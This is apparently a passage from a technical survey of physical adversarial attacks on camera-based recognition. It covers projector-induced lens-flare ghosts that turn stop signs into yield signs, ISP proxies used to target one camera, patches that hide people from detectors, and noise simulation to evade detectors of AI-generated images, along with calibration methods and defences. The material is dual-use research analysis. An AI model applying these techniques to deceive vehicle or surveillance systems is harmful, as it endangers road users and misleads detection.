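In the laboratory, the ambient light was 300 lux and the projector supplied 400 lux at one metre, so I = 4E/3 and the dimming ratio is 3/7. An object pixel of 0.70 falls to 0.30, and the ghost reaches 4/7 of its ceiling.

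The following table continues the example with an invented ceiling of 0.35 and leaves out H. The last column shows the same pixel in a camera with fixed exposure, where the object stays at 0.70 and the ghost adds r I.

| Projector light I | Dimming ratio g | Object outside the ghost | Light added by the ghost | Object inside the ghost | Inside the ghost, fixed exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
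| 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| E/3 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| 4E/3 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1 (saturated) |
| 4E | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 1 (saturated) |

### Why a darker object helps the attacker

Automatic exposure dims the ghost and the object by the same factor, so the ratio between them does not change. It helps the attacker because pixel values have a maximum. At I = 4E, the fixed-exposure camera records 0.70 outside the ghost and 1 inside it. The bright pixel is only 1.4 times as bright as its surroundings, and saturation erases any detail the pattern should add there. With automatic exposure, the values are 0.14 and 0.42, so the bright pixel is three times as bright as its surroundings and does not saturate.

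The darkening also enlarges the achievable set. Under fixed exposure, the projector cannot make any pixel darker than it was. Automatic exposure darkens the entire frame, and in the example even the pixel inside the ghost falls from 0.70 to 0.42. The object's own features also lose contrast, so a difference of 0.50 between a letter and its background shrinks to 0.10 at g = 0.20. This loss of contrast probably matters for a classifier that works directly on pixel values, but less for one that first rescales the contrast of every image.

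The natural way to test how much automatic exposure contributes to the attack is to use a camera without it. Man and colleagues could not turn on automatic exposure in their second camera, and the attack still worked 75% of the time at one metre. However, this result does not isolate the effect of exposure, because the second camera also had a different lens and they reused the channel model fitted to the first. They also tested the second camera only on creating signs that did not exist. If the background was a dark blackboard, as in their other creation tests, there was hardly any object to darken.

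Thermal cameras have a similar weakness. Some scale the image between its coldest and hottest points, so a very hot object raises the top of the scale and compresses everything else into a narrower range. In an experiment by Bhupathiraju and colleagues, this reduced a pedestrian's brightness by up to 91% and also made ghosts fade. The pedestrian dimmed by the same amount wherever they stood, as expected if a single dimming factor applies to the whole frame.

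### Moving the model to other lighting

According to Man and colleagues, an attacker can adapt the model to different lighting by inserting the current E into the dimming ratio. This is probably not enough, because in a bright scene the camera has already reduced its exposure before any projector light arrives, so the same projector light produces a lower pixel value than it would indoors. The constant r should therefore decrease as E increases. If r stays fixed, the ghost-to-object ratio is r I/x, which does not depend on the ambient light, and the attack should work as well at noon as in a dim room.

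Man and colleagues tested the attack outdoors from about four metres, with a camera on the hood of a vehicle, at roughly 40,000 lux (noon), 4,000 lux (dusk) and 30 lux (night). Every attempt at noon failed, which they attribute to the strong sunlight.

Making r inversely proportional to E would explain the failures at noon, but not the results at dusk. The projector's listed maximum of 1,200 lux at one metre would be only 75 lux at four metres, so at dusk the ghost should reach about 2% of its ceiling and be practically invisible. Yet about half of the attempts at dusk succeeded. At night the ghost should reach about 70% of its ceiling, but the success rate was slightly lower than at dusk. The vehicle's headlights were on at night and may have lit the sign. A light meter's reading may also be a poor measure of the brightness of the scene the camera recorded.

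These results also cast doubt on the paper's rule of thumb that complete success requires projector light about 4/3 as bright as the ambient light. This is the ratio of the laboratory values, 400 lux from the projector and 300 lux of ambient light. At dusk, the rule would require more than 5,000 lux, far more than the projector could supply, but every attempt to turn a stop sign into a yield sign succeeded. The ratio describes one laboratory condition in which the attack worked, so defenders should not treat it as a minimum.

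### What the model omits and how well its authors tested it

The equation has no term for blur, so it predicts sharp edges between the blocks of a pattern where the captured ghost has soft ones. The resulting error is probably small for large blocks and serious for fine detail.

The dimming ratio is a single number for the whole image. Many vehicle cameras also use local tone mapping, which brightens dark areas and darkens bright ones separately to keep detail visible in both. This could brighten the object without brightening the ghost by the same factor, and the equation would then predict an object that is too dark. Some cameras also give more weight to the centre of the frame when metering light, so the amount of dimming could depend on where the ghost and its source appear.

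Automatic exposure also takes time. The camera has to record a bright image before it can correct the exposure, and it often spreads the correction over several frames to avoid flicker. In the first frames after the projector comes on, the image is closer to the saturated pixels in the last column of the table above than to the predicted image. The equation describes the image after the exposure has settled, which may never happen during an attack that lasts only a few frames or follows a moving vehicle through changing light.

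Patterns with several colours pose a further difficulty. Man and colleagues write the equation for one pixel and calculate I from that pixel's value. But the exposure depends on the light from the whole pattern, so g must be the same for bright and dark blocks in the same frame.

The direct evidence for the model is a set of fitted curves and one example. The curves follow the measured illuminance of the projector, darkening of the white paper and brightness of the ghost. The example shows an input pattern beside the predicted and captured ghosts, and the prediction looks much closer to the capture than the input does. Man and colleagues do not report an average error over a set of test patterns, so the model's accuracy is hard to compare with that of models for light reflected off objects. They rely more on an indirect test, the agreement between emulated and physical success rates. The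 model can pass that test even if its predicted colours are wrong, as long as the errors do not change the label.

### Lens hoods, flare detection and other defences

The most direct defence is to keep the light from forming ghosts. A lens hood blocks light from the side, but according to Man and colleagues it also narrows the camera's view, which is unacceptable for many vehicles and surveillance systems. A hood that does not narrow the view blocks only light from outside the picture. This is not sufficient because, by the rule for the position of ghosts with k = 0.4, the source is closer to the centre than its ghost. Whenever the ghost is in the picture, the source is too, so a hood that blocked the source would also block part of the scene.

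Coatings reduce reflections between the glass surfaces, but Man and colleagues know of no lens that is entirely free of flare. They also mention liquid lenses, which focus by changing shape and produce fewer ghosts because they have only one reflection path. These lenses were not widely used when the paper appeared.

Software can instead look for ghosts in the finished image. Man and colleagues expected three difficulties with this: ghosts are hard to detect because they are transparent, harmless ghosts from the sun and street lamps would cause false alarms, and an attacker could optimise the pattern to fool both the detector and the classifier.

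Man, Li and Gerdes (2023) later built a defence of this kind in *Remote Perception Attacks against Camera-based Object Recognition Systems and Countermeasures*. It only checks whether a ghost overlaps an object that the system has detected, so a harmless ghost in an empty part of the sky doesn't matter. They also compare the result across positions and frames to remove false alarms. On their experimental data, the equal error rate (the error rate at the setting where the detector's miss rate equals its false alarm rate) was 5% in the worst case.

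An error rate of 5%, though low for a faint, transparent signal, may still be too high for continuous use. Suppose an attack produces one in every 1,000 objects the system checks. At this setting the detector would catch that object 95% of the time, but it would also flag about 50 genuine ones. A vehicle that ignored every flagged sign would ignore many real signs. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. A flag is probably more useful as a reason to consult another sensor than as a reason to discard the object.

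Bhupathiraju and colleagues report suppressing ghosts and another type of false image in thermal cameras with 100% accuracy in their outdoor scenarios. They also reduced the loss of detection accuracy caused by the compressed brightness scale from 50% to 4%. These figures do not apply to colour cameras, which have different optics and image processing.

Ma and Aelterman address the effects of flare in general. Their system measures the flare around each detected object and adjusts the detector's confidence accordingly, but leaves the object's class and position unchanged. If a ghost caused the detector to classify a stop sign as a yield sign, the wrong label would remain, although lower confidence could make the vehicle more cautious.

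A defence can also ignore the optics and check whether the label makes sense. In *That Person Moves Like A Car*, Man, Muller and colleagues compare an object's class with its movement over time. If an object is labelled as a person but moves like a car, the label is suspicious, whatever caused the error. The method therefore needs no model of ghosts, and they present it as an alternative to defences that cover only specific attack methods. It is probably weak against the main attack in *GhostImage*, which makes the classifier mistake one traffic sign for another, because both signs stand still.

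Man and colleagues suggest comparing detected signs with their mapped locations, which would expose a stop sign in the middle of a motorway but could not show whether an unexpected obstacle is real. They also suggest adding cameras, radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, though a capable attacker might target several sensors at once. A second camera is particularly awkward for the attacker because the beam is narrow. With the published throw ratio of 20, the projected picture is only 5 cm wide at one metre and 25 cm wide at five, so a second camera half a metre from the first would be outside the beam and record the scene without the ghost.

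## Sensor noise and image processing inside the camera

The projector models described so far map light directly to finished pixels, so their colour matrices, V for light reflected off an object and H for a lens ghost, include the camera's changes to colour. The sensor adds noise, and the image signal processor (ISP) then applies a series of operations that can shift, blur or clip a pattern. These operations differ between camera models, so a pattern can fool a classifier behind one camera and fail behind another.

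### From the sensor reading to the final image

Attackers usually improve a pattern by following a gradient, which shows how a small change in each pattern value affects the classifier's score. Computing the gradient involves multiplying the slopes of all the steps between the pattern and the score, so a single step whose slope is zero or unknown blocks the calculation.

| Step | Effect on a pattern | Does a gradient pass? |
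|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | Randomises it, and clips very bright areas | Yes for the average reading, no where the reading is clipped |
| Demosaicing | Blurs fine detail and can create false colours | Yes for simple interpolation |
| White balance | Shifts colours and can clip them | Yes while the correction factors stay fixed |
| Colour conversion | Shifts colours and can clip them | Yes, except where it clips |
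| Noise reduction | Blurs faint detail | Yes for many filters, but weakly for fine detail |
| Tone curve | Shifts brightness, by different amounts in dark and bright areas | Yes, multiplied by the slope of the curve |
| Compression | Removes faint fine detail and adds block edges | No, because rounding has zero slope almost everywhere |

The order varies between cameras, and many ISPs also sharpen the image, which can strengthen a pattern's edges.

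Each sensor pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour, so the ISP estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. In the most common layout, a quarter of the pixels have red filters, so if a perfectly sharp lens focuses a red dot on a single pixel, there is a three in four chance that a green or blue filter blocks most of it. If the dot lands on a red filter, simple interpolation spreads it over 3 by 3 pixels. A pattern made of large blocks loses only some sharpness at the edges.

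White balance multiplies each colour channel by a factor, and colour conversion multiplies each pixel's three values by a 3 by 3 matrix. Automatic white balance is hard to predict because the camera computes the factors from the whole image, so a large coloured pattern can change the colour of everything around it. Extra light similarly changes the brightness of the whole image through automatic exposure.

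JPEG compression represents each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of coarse and fine stripes and rounds the strength of each, which sets many of the faint, fine ones to zero. Rounding provides no useful gradient, so attackers can replace it with a smooth approximation when optimizing an attack.

Most of these steps have simple textbook versions, but manufacturers do not publish what their chips do. *All You Need is RAW* (Zhang, Dong and Heide, 2021) describes the modules of a hardware ISP as proprietary, non-differentiable units whose behaviour is unknown to the user. An attacker who can run the chip sees the output for each input but gets no gradient.

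### How noise changes on the way to the final image

Sensor noise has two main parts. Shot noise arises because photons reach a pixel at random, and its variance is proportional to the amount of light. Read noise comes from the electronics and does not depend on the light. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ISPCloak*, a study of attacks on detectors of AI-generated images, use the standard approximation, in which a sensor reading z has noise with variance

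a z + b,

where a sets the strength of the shot noise and b is the variance of the read noise.

Suppose a sensor pixel can count up to 10,000 photons and has a read noise of 5. At full brightness, the standard deviation is about 100, or 1% of the signal. At 100 photons, it is about 11, or 11% of the signal. After a tone curve with exponent 1/2.2, the bright pixel varies by about 1.2 levels out of 255 and the dark one by about 1.6. The tone curve has made the noise nearly equal in the two pixels, although it was nine times as large in the bright one before. This may be why a simple Gaussian distribution worked for Man and colleagues, who measured finished pixels inside a ghost.

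Sensor noise starts out independent from pixel to pixel, but demosaicing and noise reduction mix neighbouring values, so the errors in nearby pixels tend to have the same sign. Averaging 64 independent pixels reduces the noise to an eighth, but averaging 64 correlated pixels reduces it by less. A channel model that adds independent noise to every finished pixel therefore probably underestimates how much whole blocks of a pattern vary between captures.

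### Settling time and repeated captures

In dim light, cameras amplify the sensor signal, which makes the noise more visible. Lovisotto and colleagues found small differences between consecutive frames of a motionless stop sign and removed them by taking the median of 10 frames at every pixel.

They also found that the average colour in the camera's image took a few frames to stabilise after each new projection, which they describe as smoothing over time. Many cameras reduce video noise by blending each frame with earlier ones, which would have this effect, but slow adjustment of the exposure or white balance could look similar. They left 10 frames without any projection between test colours to let the camera recover.

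A model with memory can describe blending:

y_k = α T(p_k, x) + (1 − α) y_(k−1),

where y_k is frame k and α is the weight of the new frame. With α = 0.5, a new pattern reaches 50% of its full effect in the first frame, 75% in the second, 88% in the third and 94% in the fourth. If the label changes only at 90%, the attack begins to work a tenth of a second late at 30 frames per second.

Images of a static scene also change over longer periods. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) introduces PAPLA, a method for optimising patches while a projector displays them. Biton, Shams and colleagues also photographed a static laboratory scene without projection. They used a stereo camera, a phone and a dashboard camera, and took four pictures with each, 30 seconds apart. On average, 78.26% of the pixels differed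 from one picture to the next.

A pixel counts as changed even if it differs by only one level, so a high percentage doesn't imply severe instability. Suppose the three colour values vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.36 levels, and the camera rounds them to whole numbers. About 78% of pixels will then differ between two pictures in at least one value. If the count treats the three colour values separately, the noise must be about 1.3 levels to reach the same percentage. Either amount of noise would be invisible and would hardly affect a projected pattern that adds 40 levels.

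The measurements for the individual cameras also show that the count is a poor guide to the size of the change.

| Camera | Pixels changed | Largest change in any value |
|---|---|---|
| ZED2i stereo camera | 89.5% | 72 levels |
| iPhone 16 | 73.6% | 49 levels |
| YI dashboard camera | 71.7% | 103 levels |

These are averages of the three comparisons for each camera. The dashboard camera had the fewest changed pixels but the largest single change. The largest change is not representative either, because it is one value among millions and could come from a slight movement at a sharp edge.

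The L2 distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, is more informative. It averaged 8,264. Because it grows with the size of the image, dividing it by the square root of the number of values gives the typical change per value. For a colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that would be 3.3 levels. This could matter for a digital attack that changes each value by a few levels, but much less for a strong projection.

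Biton and colleagues conclude that noise in the recordings contributes to the failure of digitally optimised patches in the physical world. Their measurements show that the recorded values change, but don't establish that these changes weaken an attack. A direct test would be to add the measured differences to digital images of a patch and check whether the detector's confidence recovers. It would also help to separate frame-to-frame noise, which a median removes, from slow drift in the lamps or camera settings, which remains after taking a median.

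### A differentiable stand-in for a hardware ISP

*Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (Phan, Mannan and Heide, 2021) dealt with the missing gradient by training a neural network, the proxy, to imitate the ISP. The proxy takes RAW data (the sensor readings before processing) and predicts the finished colour image. Its first layer does simple demosaicing, and a U-Net, a common network for converting one image into another, performs the remaining processing. Training minimises the average absolute difference between the proxy's output and the real ISP's image. Each update of the pattern then uses the gradient computed through the proxy.

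The proxy's images looked much like the real ones, but attacks computed with it often failed on the real ISP. The proxy was trained to match the ISP's output, but the attack depends on how that output changes with the input. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to a straight line with slope 1 never changes its value by more than 0.01, but the slope then ranges from −9 to 11. A proxy with a similar error would predict images very accurately but be useless for computing an attack.

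Phan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the proxy around the images they wanted to attack. They used the existing proxy to compute adversarial versions of each image, with random target classes and strengths, passed these through the real ISP, and trained the proxy further on the results. This "local proxy" learns how the ISP responds to small adversarial changes as well as to ordinary photographs. The attacker must be able to feed chosen RAW files into the same ISP but does not need to know its design.

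### Fooling one camera and sparing the others

With gradients for several ISPs, Phan and colleagues looked for changes that fool one of them and leave the others unaffected. For a RAW image z, an attacked ISP A, a set of other ISPs B and a classifier C, they minimise

L(C(A(z + p)), t) + Σ_B L(C(B(z + p)), C(B(z))),

where t is the chosen class and p has to stay within a fixed limit. L is the cross-entropy, a measure of how far a classifier's output is from a desired output. The first term is small when the classifier behind A outputs the chosen class. The sum is small when the classifier's probabilities behind the other ISPs stay as they were without the attack.

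Phan and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images with two hardware ISPs and two simple software ones. They photographed the images on a monitor, then added the pattern digitally to the RAW files. All four ISPs fed the same classifier, a ResNet-101 that they had fine-tuned on ISP images so that colour differences alone would not cause errors.

| Attacked ISP | Success, ignoring other ISPs | Highest transfer | Success, sparing other ISPs | Highest transfer |
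|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 39.7% | 92.2% | 4.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 | 94.4% | 34.3% | 93.8% | 4.8% |
| Demosaicing and smoothing filter | 97.3% | 94.3% | 97.3% | 4.7% |
| Demosaicing only | 98.2% | 40.4% | 98.2% | 4.8% |

Success means that the classifier behind the attacked ISP output the chosen class. Transfer is the share of attacks that caused a wrong label behind another ISP, and the table gives the worst case. (Phan and colleagues use "untargeted" for attacks that ignore the other ISPs, although these also aim for a chosen class.)

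When the attack was designed to spare the other ISPs, its success rate fell by at most 1.3 points, and the highest transfer rates to those ISPs fell below 5%. The paper's headline figure of 92% probably refers to the Movidius chip, and counts all successful attacks on it, whether or not they also affected another ISP.

The two software ISPs differ only in the smoothing filter, so they also give a rare view of what a single processing step does. Patterns made for the ISP with the filter caused errors 94.3% of the time on the ISP without it, but the rate was only 40.4% in the other direction. This is probably because a pattern optimised through the filter contains mostly detail that survives smoothing, while one optimised without it relies partly on fine detail that the filter removes.

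These ISP attacks add the pattern after the sensor, so the attacker would need access to the data on its way to the ISP. They show that the differences between ISPs are large enough to exploit, but not that an attacker could exploit them by changing the scene.

The lens experiment comes closer to this. The monitor displayed the altered image, and the proxy covered everything from the displayed image to the finished pixels, including the lens and the sensor. The ISP was always the ARM chip, and the lens was either a commercial model or a simple plastic one with three elements. The attacks fooled the targeted camera about 90% of the time and transferred to the other lens in fewer than 10% of cases. The attack patterns had different stripes and textures for each lens, and Phan and colleagues believe these exploit levels of detail that one lens transmits better than the other.

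On their project page, Phan and colleagues compare this with an attack that ignores the camera. With the plastic lens and the same limit on the pattern, the attack succeeded 0.1% of the time when they assumed that the camera preserved the pattern and up to 95% of the time when they modelled it. This is strong evidence that a subtle, targeted pattern needs a channel model. The comparison does not show which part of the camera matters most, because it adds the display, lens, sensor and ISP together. The monitor and camera were also in fixed positions, and a pattern that depends on such fine detail would probably be sensitive to movement.

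A robustness test on a classifier therefore covers only the camera used in the test, and a new lens or a software update to the ISP could change the result. Defenders can use this dependence by watching the same scene with two cameras that have different ISPs. A pattern made for one camera will often fail on the other, and the disagreement between the classifier's outputs would reveal the attack. This works less well if the attacker knows about both cameras and optimises the pattern for both.

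### Patterns for many cameras

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues tried to make a printed patch that hides a person from a detector whichever camera takes the picture. Their method, Camera-Agnostic Patch (CAP), also uses a U-Net as a proxy, but this one has six adjustable settings. Four control brightness and contrast, hue and saturation, the tone curve and colour correction, and two control noise reduction. They trained the U-Net on 2,270 image pairs from an open-source ISP simulator.

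CAP alternates between two searches. For 20 steps, it changes the patch to make the detector miss more people. For the next 20, it holds the patch fixed and changes the ISP settings to make the detector find them again. This should produce a patch that works even with the settings least favourable to it, whereas expectation over transformation optimizes average performance over random settings.

Wei and colleagues photographed one person carrying each patch with two conventional cameras and four phones, taking 20 pictures per camera.

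| Patch | Range across six cameras | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch, an earlier method | 0–35% | 17.5% |
| CAP without the simulated ISP | 55–85% | 70.0% |
| CAP with random ISP settings | 50–80% | 68.3% |
| Full CAP | 90–100% | 95.8% |

CAP already reached 70% without the ISP, so most of its improvement over AdvPatch did not depend on the ISP. Simulating an ISP with random settings brought no further gain, and the result rose to 95.8% only when the method searched for unfavourable settings. However, each row is based on one patch, and another run of the same method might have produced a better or worse one.

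The evidence that the cameras caused the differences is weaker than it looks. Without the simulated ISP, the success rates ranged from 11 to 17 out of 20. If all six cameras were equally easy to fool and the pictures were independent, differences at least this large would occur by chance in about a third of experiments.

Wei and colleagues tried JPEG compression as a defence, but it unexpectedly raised the attack's success rate from 70.0% to 90.8% for the patch made without the ISP, and from 68.3% to 89.2% for the one made with random settings. For the full method, success fell slightly, from 95.8% to 93.3%, so its lead over the patch made without the ISP shrank from 25.8 points to 2.5. Many of the original pictures were probably close to the detector's threshold, so even mild processing could change the outcome. Retraining the detector on adversarial patches worked much better. It reduced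 the full method's success to between 0% and 10.8%, and the detector's accuracy on ordinary images fell by no more than about one point.

Wei and colleagues' software tests give little support to their description of the ISP as a natural defence that weakens attacks. With four different ISP settings, almost every attack method had a higher success rate than without the ISP. Patches of random noise also counted as successful slightly more often, so the processing seems to have made people harder to detect in general.

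Wei and colleagues pass only the patch through the simulated ISP and paste the result into a finished photograph, while a real ISP processes the patch and its surroundings together. The simulated ISP can therefore brighten the patch relative to the person wearing it, which a single brightness setting in a real camera would not do. The simulation also leaves out exposure time, aperture and sensor sensitivity, so it does not cover changes in sensor noise or clipping in dim or bright scenes.

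*ProjAttacker* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses an ISP proxy with the same six settings and the same number of training pairs for patterns projected onto faces. Before the proxy, a "light reflection function" combines the spectra of the projector and sunlight with the reflectance of skin. This function resembles the integral for the colour matrix V, but it uses standard curves for human colour vision in place of the sensitivity of a camera's colour channels. The model is therefore independent of any particular camera, but it relies on the simulated ISP settings to cover the differences between real sensors. The reflectance curve is for Asian skin, so the predicted colours may be less accurate for other people.

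### Simulated camera noise against image detectors

*ISPCloak* simulates a camera's ISP to help AI-generated images evade detectors, which can exploit the absence of real camera noise in those images. Zhao and colleagues first remove some of the traces that image generators leave behind. They then convert the image to simulated RAW data with a neural network, add shot and read noise, and convert it back. The conversion back gives the noise the correlations between pixels and colours that an ISP produces. The method needs no gradient and processes 1,000 images in 32 seconds.

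A detector called SAFE classified 81.54% of the images as real. Without the conversion to RAW data and back, the figure was 62.73% at the same noise settings. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the realistic noise that the ISP creates, but the conversion also almost tripled the average L2 distance from the original image, and larger changes may fool a detector whether or not they are realistic. A fairer comparison would adjust both versions to the same distance.

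The results for the two types of noise also fit the explanation poorly. The paper treats shot noise, which grows with brightness, as the signature of a real photograph. Yet shot noise alone had a success rate of only 46.29%, while read noise alone reached 80.61%, almost as high as both together. These rates come from emulation, since the attack used no real camera. Photographing generated images from a screen or a print would show whether a real sensor and ISP have the same effect.

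## Estimating the channel from calibration images

To fit a channel model, researchers usually treat the projector and camera as black boxes and look for parameters that reproduce photographs of known patterns. Columbia University's *Project Anywhere*, the research project behind the compensation method of Nayar and colleagues, describes the goal as a mapping from projector colours to camera colours on an unknown surface. A projector with 256 levels per colour channel can show about 16.8 million colours, too many to photograph. Researchers therefore calibrate on a small sample and rely on assumptions about the channel to predict the rest.

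### A colour matrix from 100 random colours

A lens ghost needs only one colour matrix, because its light never touches a surface. To fit this matrix, H, Man and colleagues projected 100 random colours at 30% lamp power and recorded the ghost against a dark background. The background makes the object's pixel x nearly zero, which leaves y = g r I H p/|p|. They had already fitted the dimming ratio g, the constant r and the projector's illuminance I, so they could divide the brightness out:

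u = p/|p|, w = y/(g r I), w = H u.

Let U be the table whose 100 rows are the normalised projected colours u, and W the table of the normalised measured colours w. Ordinary least squares chooses the H that minimises the sum of squared differences between measured and predicted values. The solution has a closed form:

H = ((UᵀU)⁻¹ UᵀW)ᵀ.

A small invented example with three colours and only two channels, red and green, shows the calculation.

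| Projected colour u | Measured colour w | Colour predicted by the fitted H |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.50, 0.02) | (0.51, 0.01) |
| (0, 1) | (0.10, 0.50) | (0.11, 0.49) |
| (1, 1) | (0.63, 0.49) | (0.62, 0.50) |

Here UᵀU has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and UᵀW has the rows (1.13, 0.51) and (0.73, 0.99). The formula gives an H with the rows (0.51, 0.11) and (0.01, 0.49). No matrix fits all the measurements exactly, because the red readings for the first two colours add up to 0.60 and the third is 0.63. Least squares spreads this 0.03 difference evenly across the three readings.

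One hundred colours give 300 readings for nine unknowns, so random errors largely cancel. If the colours are uniformly random and the readings in W have independent errors of the same typical size, the error in each entry of H is about a fifth of that size. Projecting pure red, green and blue 33 times each would reduce the effect of noise slightly more, but would not test whether the camera's response to a mixture is the sum of its responses to the parts.

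Averaging does not remove errors in the brightness correction. At 30% lamp power, the published brightness curve gives 96% of the projector's maximum for a colour whose largest value is 1, but 4% for one whose largest value is 0.3. Dividing a faint ghost by such a small number magnifies its noise, yet ordinary least squares weights dark and bright colours equally. Weighting each colour by its expected precision would be an easy improvement.

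The correction also calculates I from only the largest of the three colour values, so full red and full white count as equally bright, although white switches on all three channels. Automatic exposure probably darkens the white image more than the equation predicts. A fixed matrix cannot represent this difference, so the fitted H would be a compromise between pure and mixed colours.

### Six images for a surface with many colours

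When the projector lights an object, each pixel may need its own matrix. Gnanasambandam and colleagues estimate the channel at every pixel using six projected images. The first is a uniform grey at level 85 out of 255, and the next three each raise only one colour (red, green or blue) to 140. The fifth is a uniform grey at 140, and the sixth sweeps repeatedly through all 256 levels across the picture.

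Subtracting the first photograph from the one with more red removes the background light and the two channels that did not change. The remaining change in the camera's red, green and blue values is proportional to the first column of V, the colour mixing matrix. Dividing by the change in red gives that column up to a scale factor, and the other two pairs of photographs give the other columns. Multiplying a photograph by the inverse of this scaled matrix undoes the colour mixing. At each pixel, the unmixed reading q for one channel then depends on that channel's input alone:

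q(p) = v M(p) + c.

M is the projector response. The factor v depends on the surface and c on the background light, so both vary from pixel to pixel. To remove them, Gnanasambandam and colleagues compare each reading with the readings at the two grey levels:

n(p) = [q(p) − q(85)] / [q(140) − q(85)] = [M(p) − M(85)] / [M(140) − M(85)].

The subtractions cancel c, and the division cancels v. The darkening of the projected image towards its corners cancels too, because it multiplies v.

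For example, suppose M(p) = p^2.2, where p ranges from 0 to 1. One pixel has v = 0.60 and c = 0.15, and a darker one has v = 0.10 and c = 0.05.

| Input level | Reading at the bright pixel | Reading at the dark pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 85 | 0.2035 | 0.0589 |
| 140 | 0.3104 | 0.0767 |
| 204 | 0.5172 | 0.1112 |

The ratio for level 204 is 2.9 at both pixels. A pixel under one part of the sweep can therefore supply the point for level 204, and a pixel on a different surface can supply the point for level 30. The pixels of one photograph trace the whole response curve, and Gnanasambandam and colleagues fit an increasing function through them. Without the ratio, they would need 256 photographs, one per level. Nayar and colleagues used 255 images to measure a separate curve at every pixel, although they note that fewer would be enough because the curve is smooth.

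### Predicting a pixel without knowing V or M

Doubling M and halving V leaves every photograph unchanged, so calibration images alone cannot fix the scale of either. A prediction only needs their combined effect. By definition, n is 0 at level 85 and 1 at level 140. Substituting these values into the forward model of Gnanasambandam and colleagues reduces it to

y(p) = y₈₅ + n_R(p_R) (y_R − y₈₅) + n_G(p_G) (y_G − y₈₅) + n_B(p_B) (y_B − y₈₅).

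Here y₈₅ is the photograph under the darker grey, and y_R, y_G and y_B are the photographs with one channel raised. The predicted image is a weighted combination of four photographs, with weights from the response curves. Running the calculation backwards, from a desired pixel to a projector input, means unmixing the pixel, computing its ratio and looking up the level that produces it. (The printed formula for this step has a denominator that subtracts an image from itself and so equals zero. The ratio above gives the correct one.)

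Using only four photographs makes the prediction sensitive to noise. Each pixel has 12 unknowns, nine for colour mixing and three for the starting brightness, and the photographs provide exactly 12 readings, so there are no extra readings to average out noise. With the curve p^2.2, n reaches 5.1 at level 255, so an error of one level in a single-channel difference becomes an error of about five levels at full brightness. Clipping in the camera makes predictions for bright inputs even less accurate.

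At the dark end, the backward calculation becomes inaccurate instead, because the curve is nearly flat and many input levels produce almost the same light. On the bright pixel in the example, an error of one level in the photograph shifts the estimated input by less than one level near p = 0.9, but by about 12 levels near p = 0.1. These errors are a good reason to keep the attack in the middle of the projector's range, as OPAD does.

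The ratio cancels a surface's colour, but it is still noisier for dark surfaces. The two grey photographs differ by 27 levels at the bright pixel and by 4.5 at the dark one, so an error of one level in that difference changes the ratio by about 4% at the bright pixel and 22% at the dark one. A sweep that crosses enough bright pixels should still produce a good curve, but predictions for dark pixels will remain noisy.

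### Hidden assumptions in the six images

The six-image method assumes that each projector channel works independently. Nayar and colleagues found the model a reasonable approximation, even though DLP projectors, which form images with tiny mirrors, add a white component that depends on all three input values. The six images also allow a check on this assumption, because the three single-channel changes should add up to the change between the two greys. For example, if raising the projector's red, green and blue inputs separately increases a pixel's green value by 1, 18 and 2 levels, the brighter grey should increase it by 21. A different result points to a white component, a camera tone curve or a change in exposure.

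The tone curve has only a small effect on the ratio. If the camera raises each light level to the power 1/2.2, the two pixels in the example give ratios of 2.5 and 2.6 instead of the same value. Without background light, the two ratios would be equal, because a power curve turns a surface's brightness factor into another constant factor. The tone curve affects colour mixing more, because it acts on sums of light from several channels. Measuring the camera's response beforehand, as Nayar and colleagues do, avoids the problem and requires only a calibration chart or several exposures of the same scene.

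The sweep also requires knowing which projector pixel lights each camera pixel. Nayar and colleagues determined this with 10 additional images. They divided the projected picture into 1,024 squares and gave each a 10-digit binary number. Each image showed one digit of every square's number as light or dark. They then fitted smooth curves between the squares, with a maximum error below 0.6 projector pixels. A new scene therefore requires 16 images, including the six colour images, and moving the camera, projector or object invalidates both the alignment and the colour estimates.

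Gnanasambandam and colleagues tested whether such detailed calibration is worth the effort. They ran the same attack on a real book with their own channel model and with the single colour correction that Nguyen and colleagues had developed for faces, trying 15 target classes with each. The attack succeeded for 10 classes with the detailed model and three with the simple correction. In all seven cases where the results differed, the detailed model succeeded, which would be unlikely if the two were equally good. The test used only one book, so it does not show how large the advantage is on other objects. The advantage should be smallest on a uniformly coloured surface, where one matrix describes most pixels well.

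### A small neural network fitted to 27 colours

Lovisotto and colleagues assumed less about the physics and let a neural network learn the relation between colours. They photographed a stop sign without projection and then with each of 27 uniform colours projected onto it, covering every combination of three levels per colour channel. For each image, they took the median of 10 frames. Because each projection was a single colour, they could fit the model without matching projector pixels to camera pixels.

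Next, they grouped the pixels that had exactly the same colour in the photograph without projection. For each group and each projected colour, they averaged the perceived colours, which gave triples (surface colour, projected colour, average perceived colour). A network with two hidden layers takes the first two colours as six input numbers and predicts the third. Training minimises the sum of the absolute errors in the three colour channels. Recording the video and fitting the network each took less than two minutes.

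The network can learn clipping and the camera's tone curve from the examples, so it does not need separate response curves or the assumption that colours add. It learned different behaviour for the white and red areas of the sign, with more blue tones on the white and various reds on the red.

Lovisotto and colleagues found three levels per channel accurate enough, even though that seems very few for a curved projector response. This is probably because they fitted the camera's final pixel values. If the projector raises its input to the power 2.2 and the camera applies the power 1/2.2, the two curves cancel in a dark room, and pixel values rise almost linearly with the input. Background light disturbs this cancellation, and a projector with an S-shaped response would need more levels.

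Averaging pixels of the same colour reduces noise but discards their positions. Suppose two white pixels look identical without projection, but one lies near the bright centre of the beam and the other near its edge. The projector raises their values to 250 and 230. The training data contain only the average, 240, so even a network that fits the data perfectly will be wrong by 10 levels at both pixels. Averaging also hides glossy spots and merges materials that look alike under room light but reflect the projector's colours differently.

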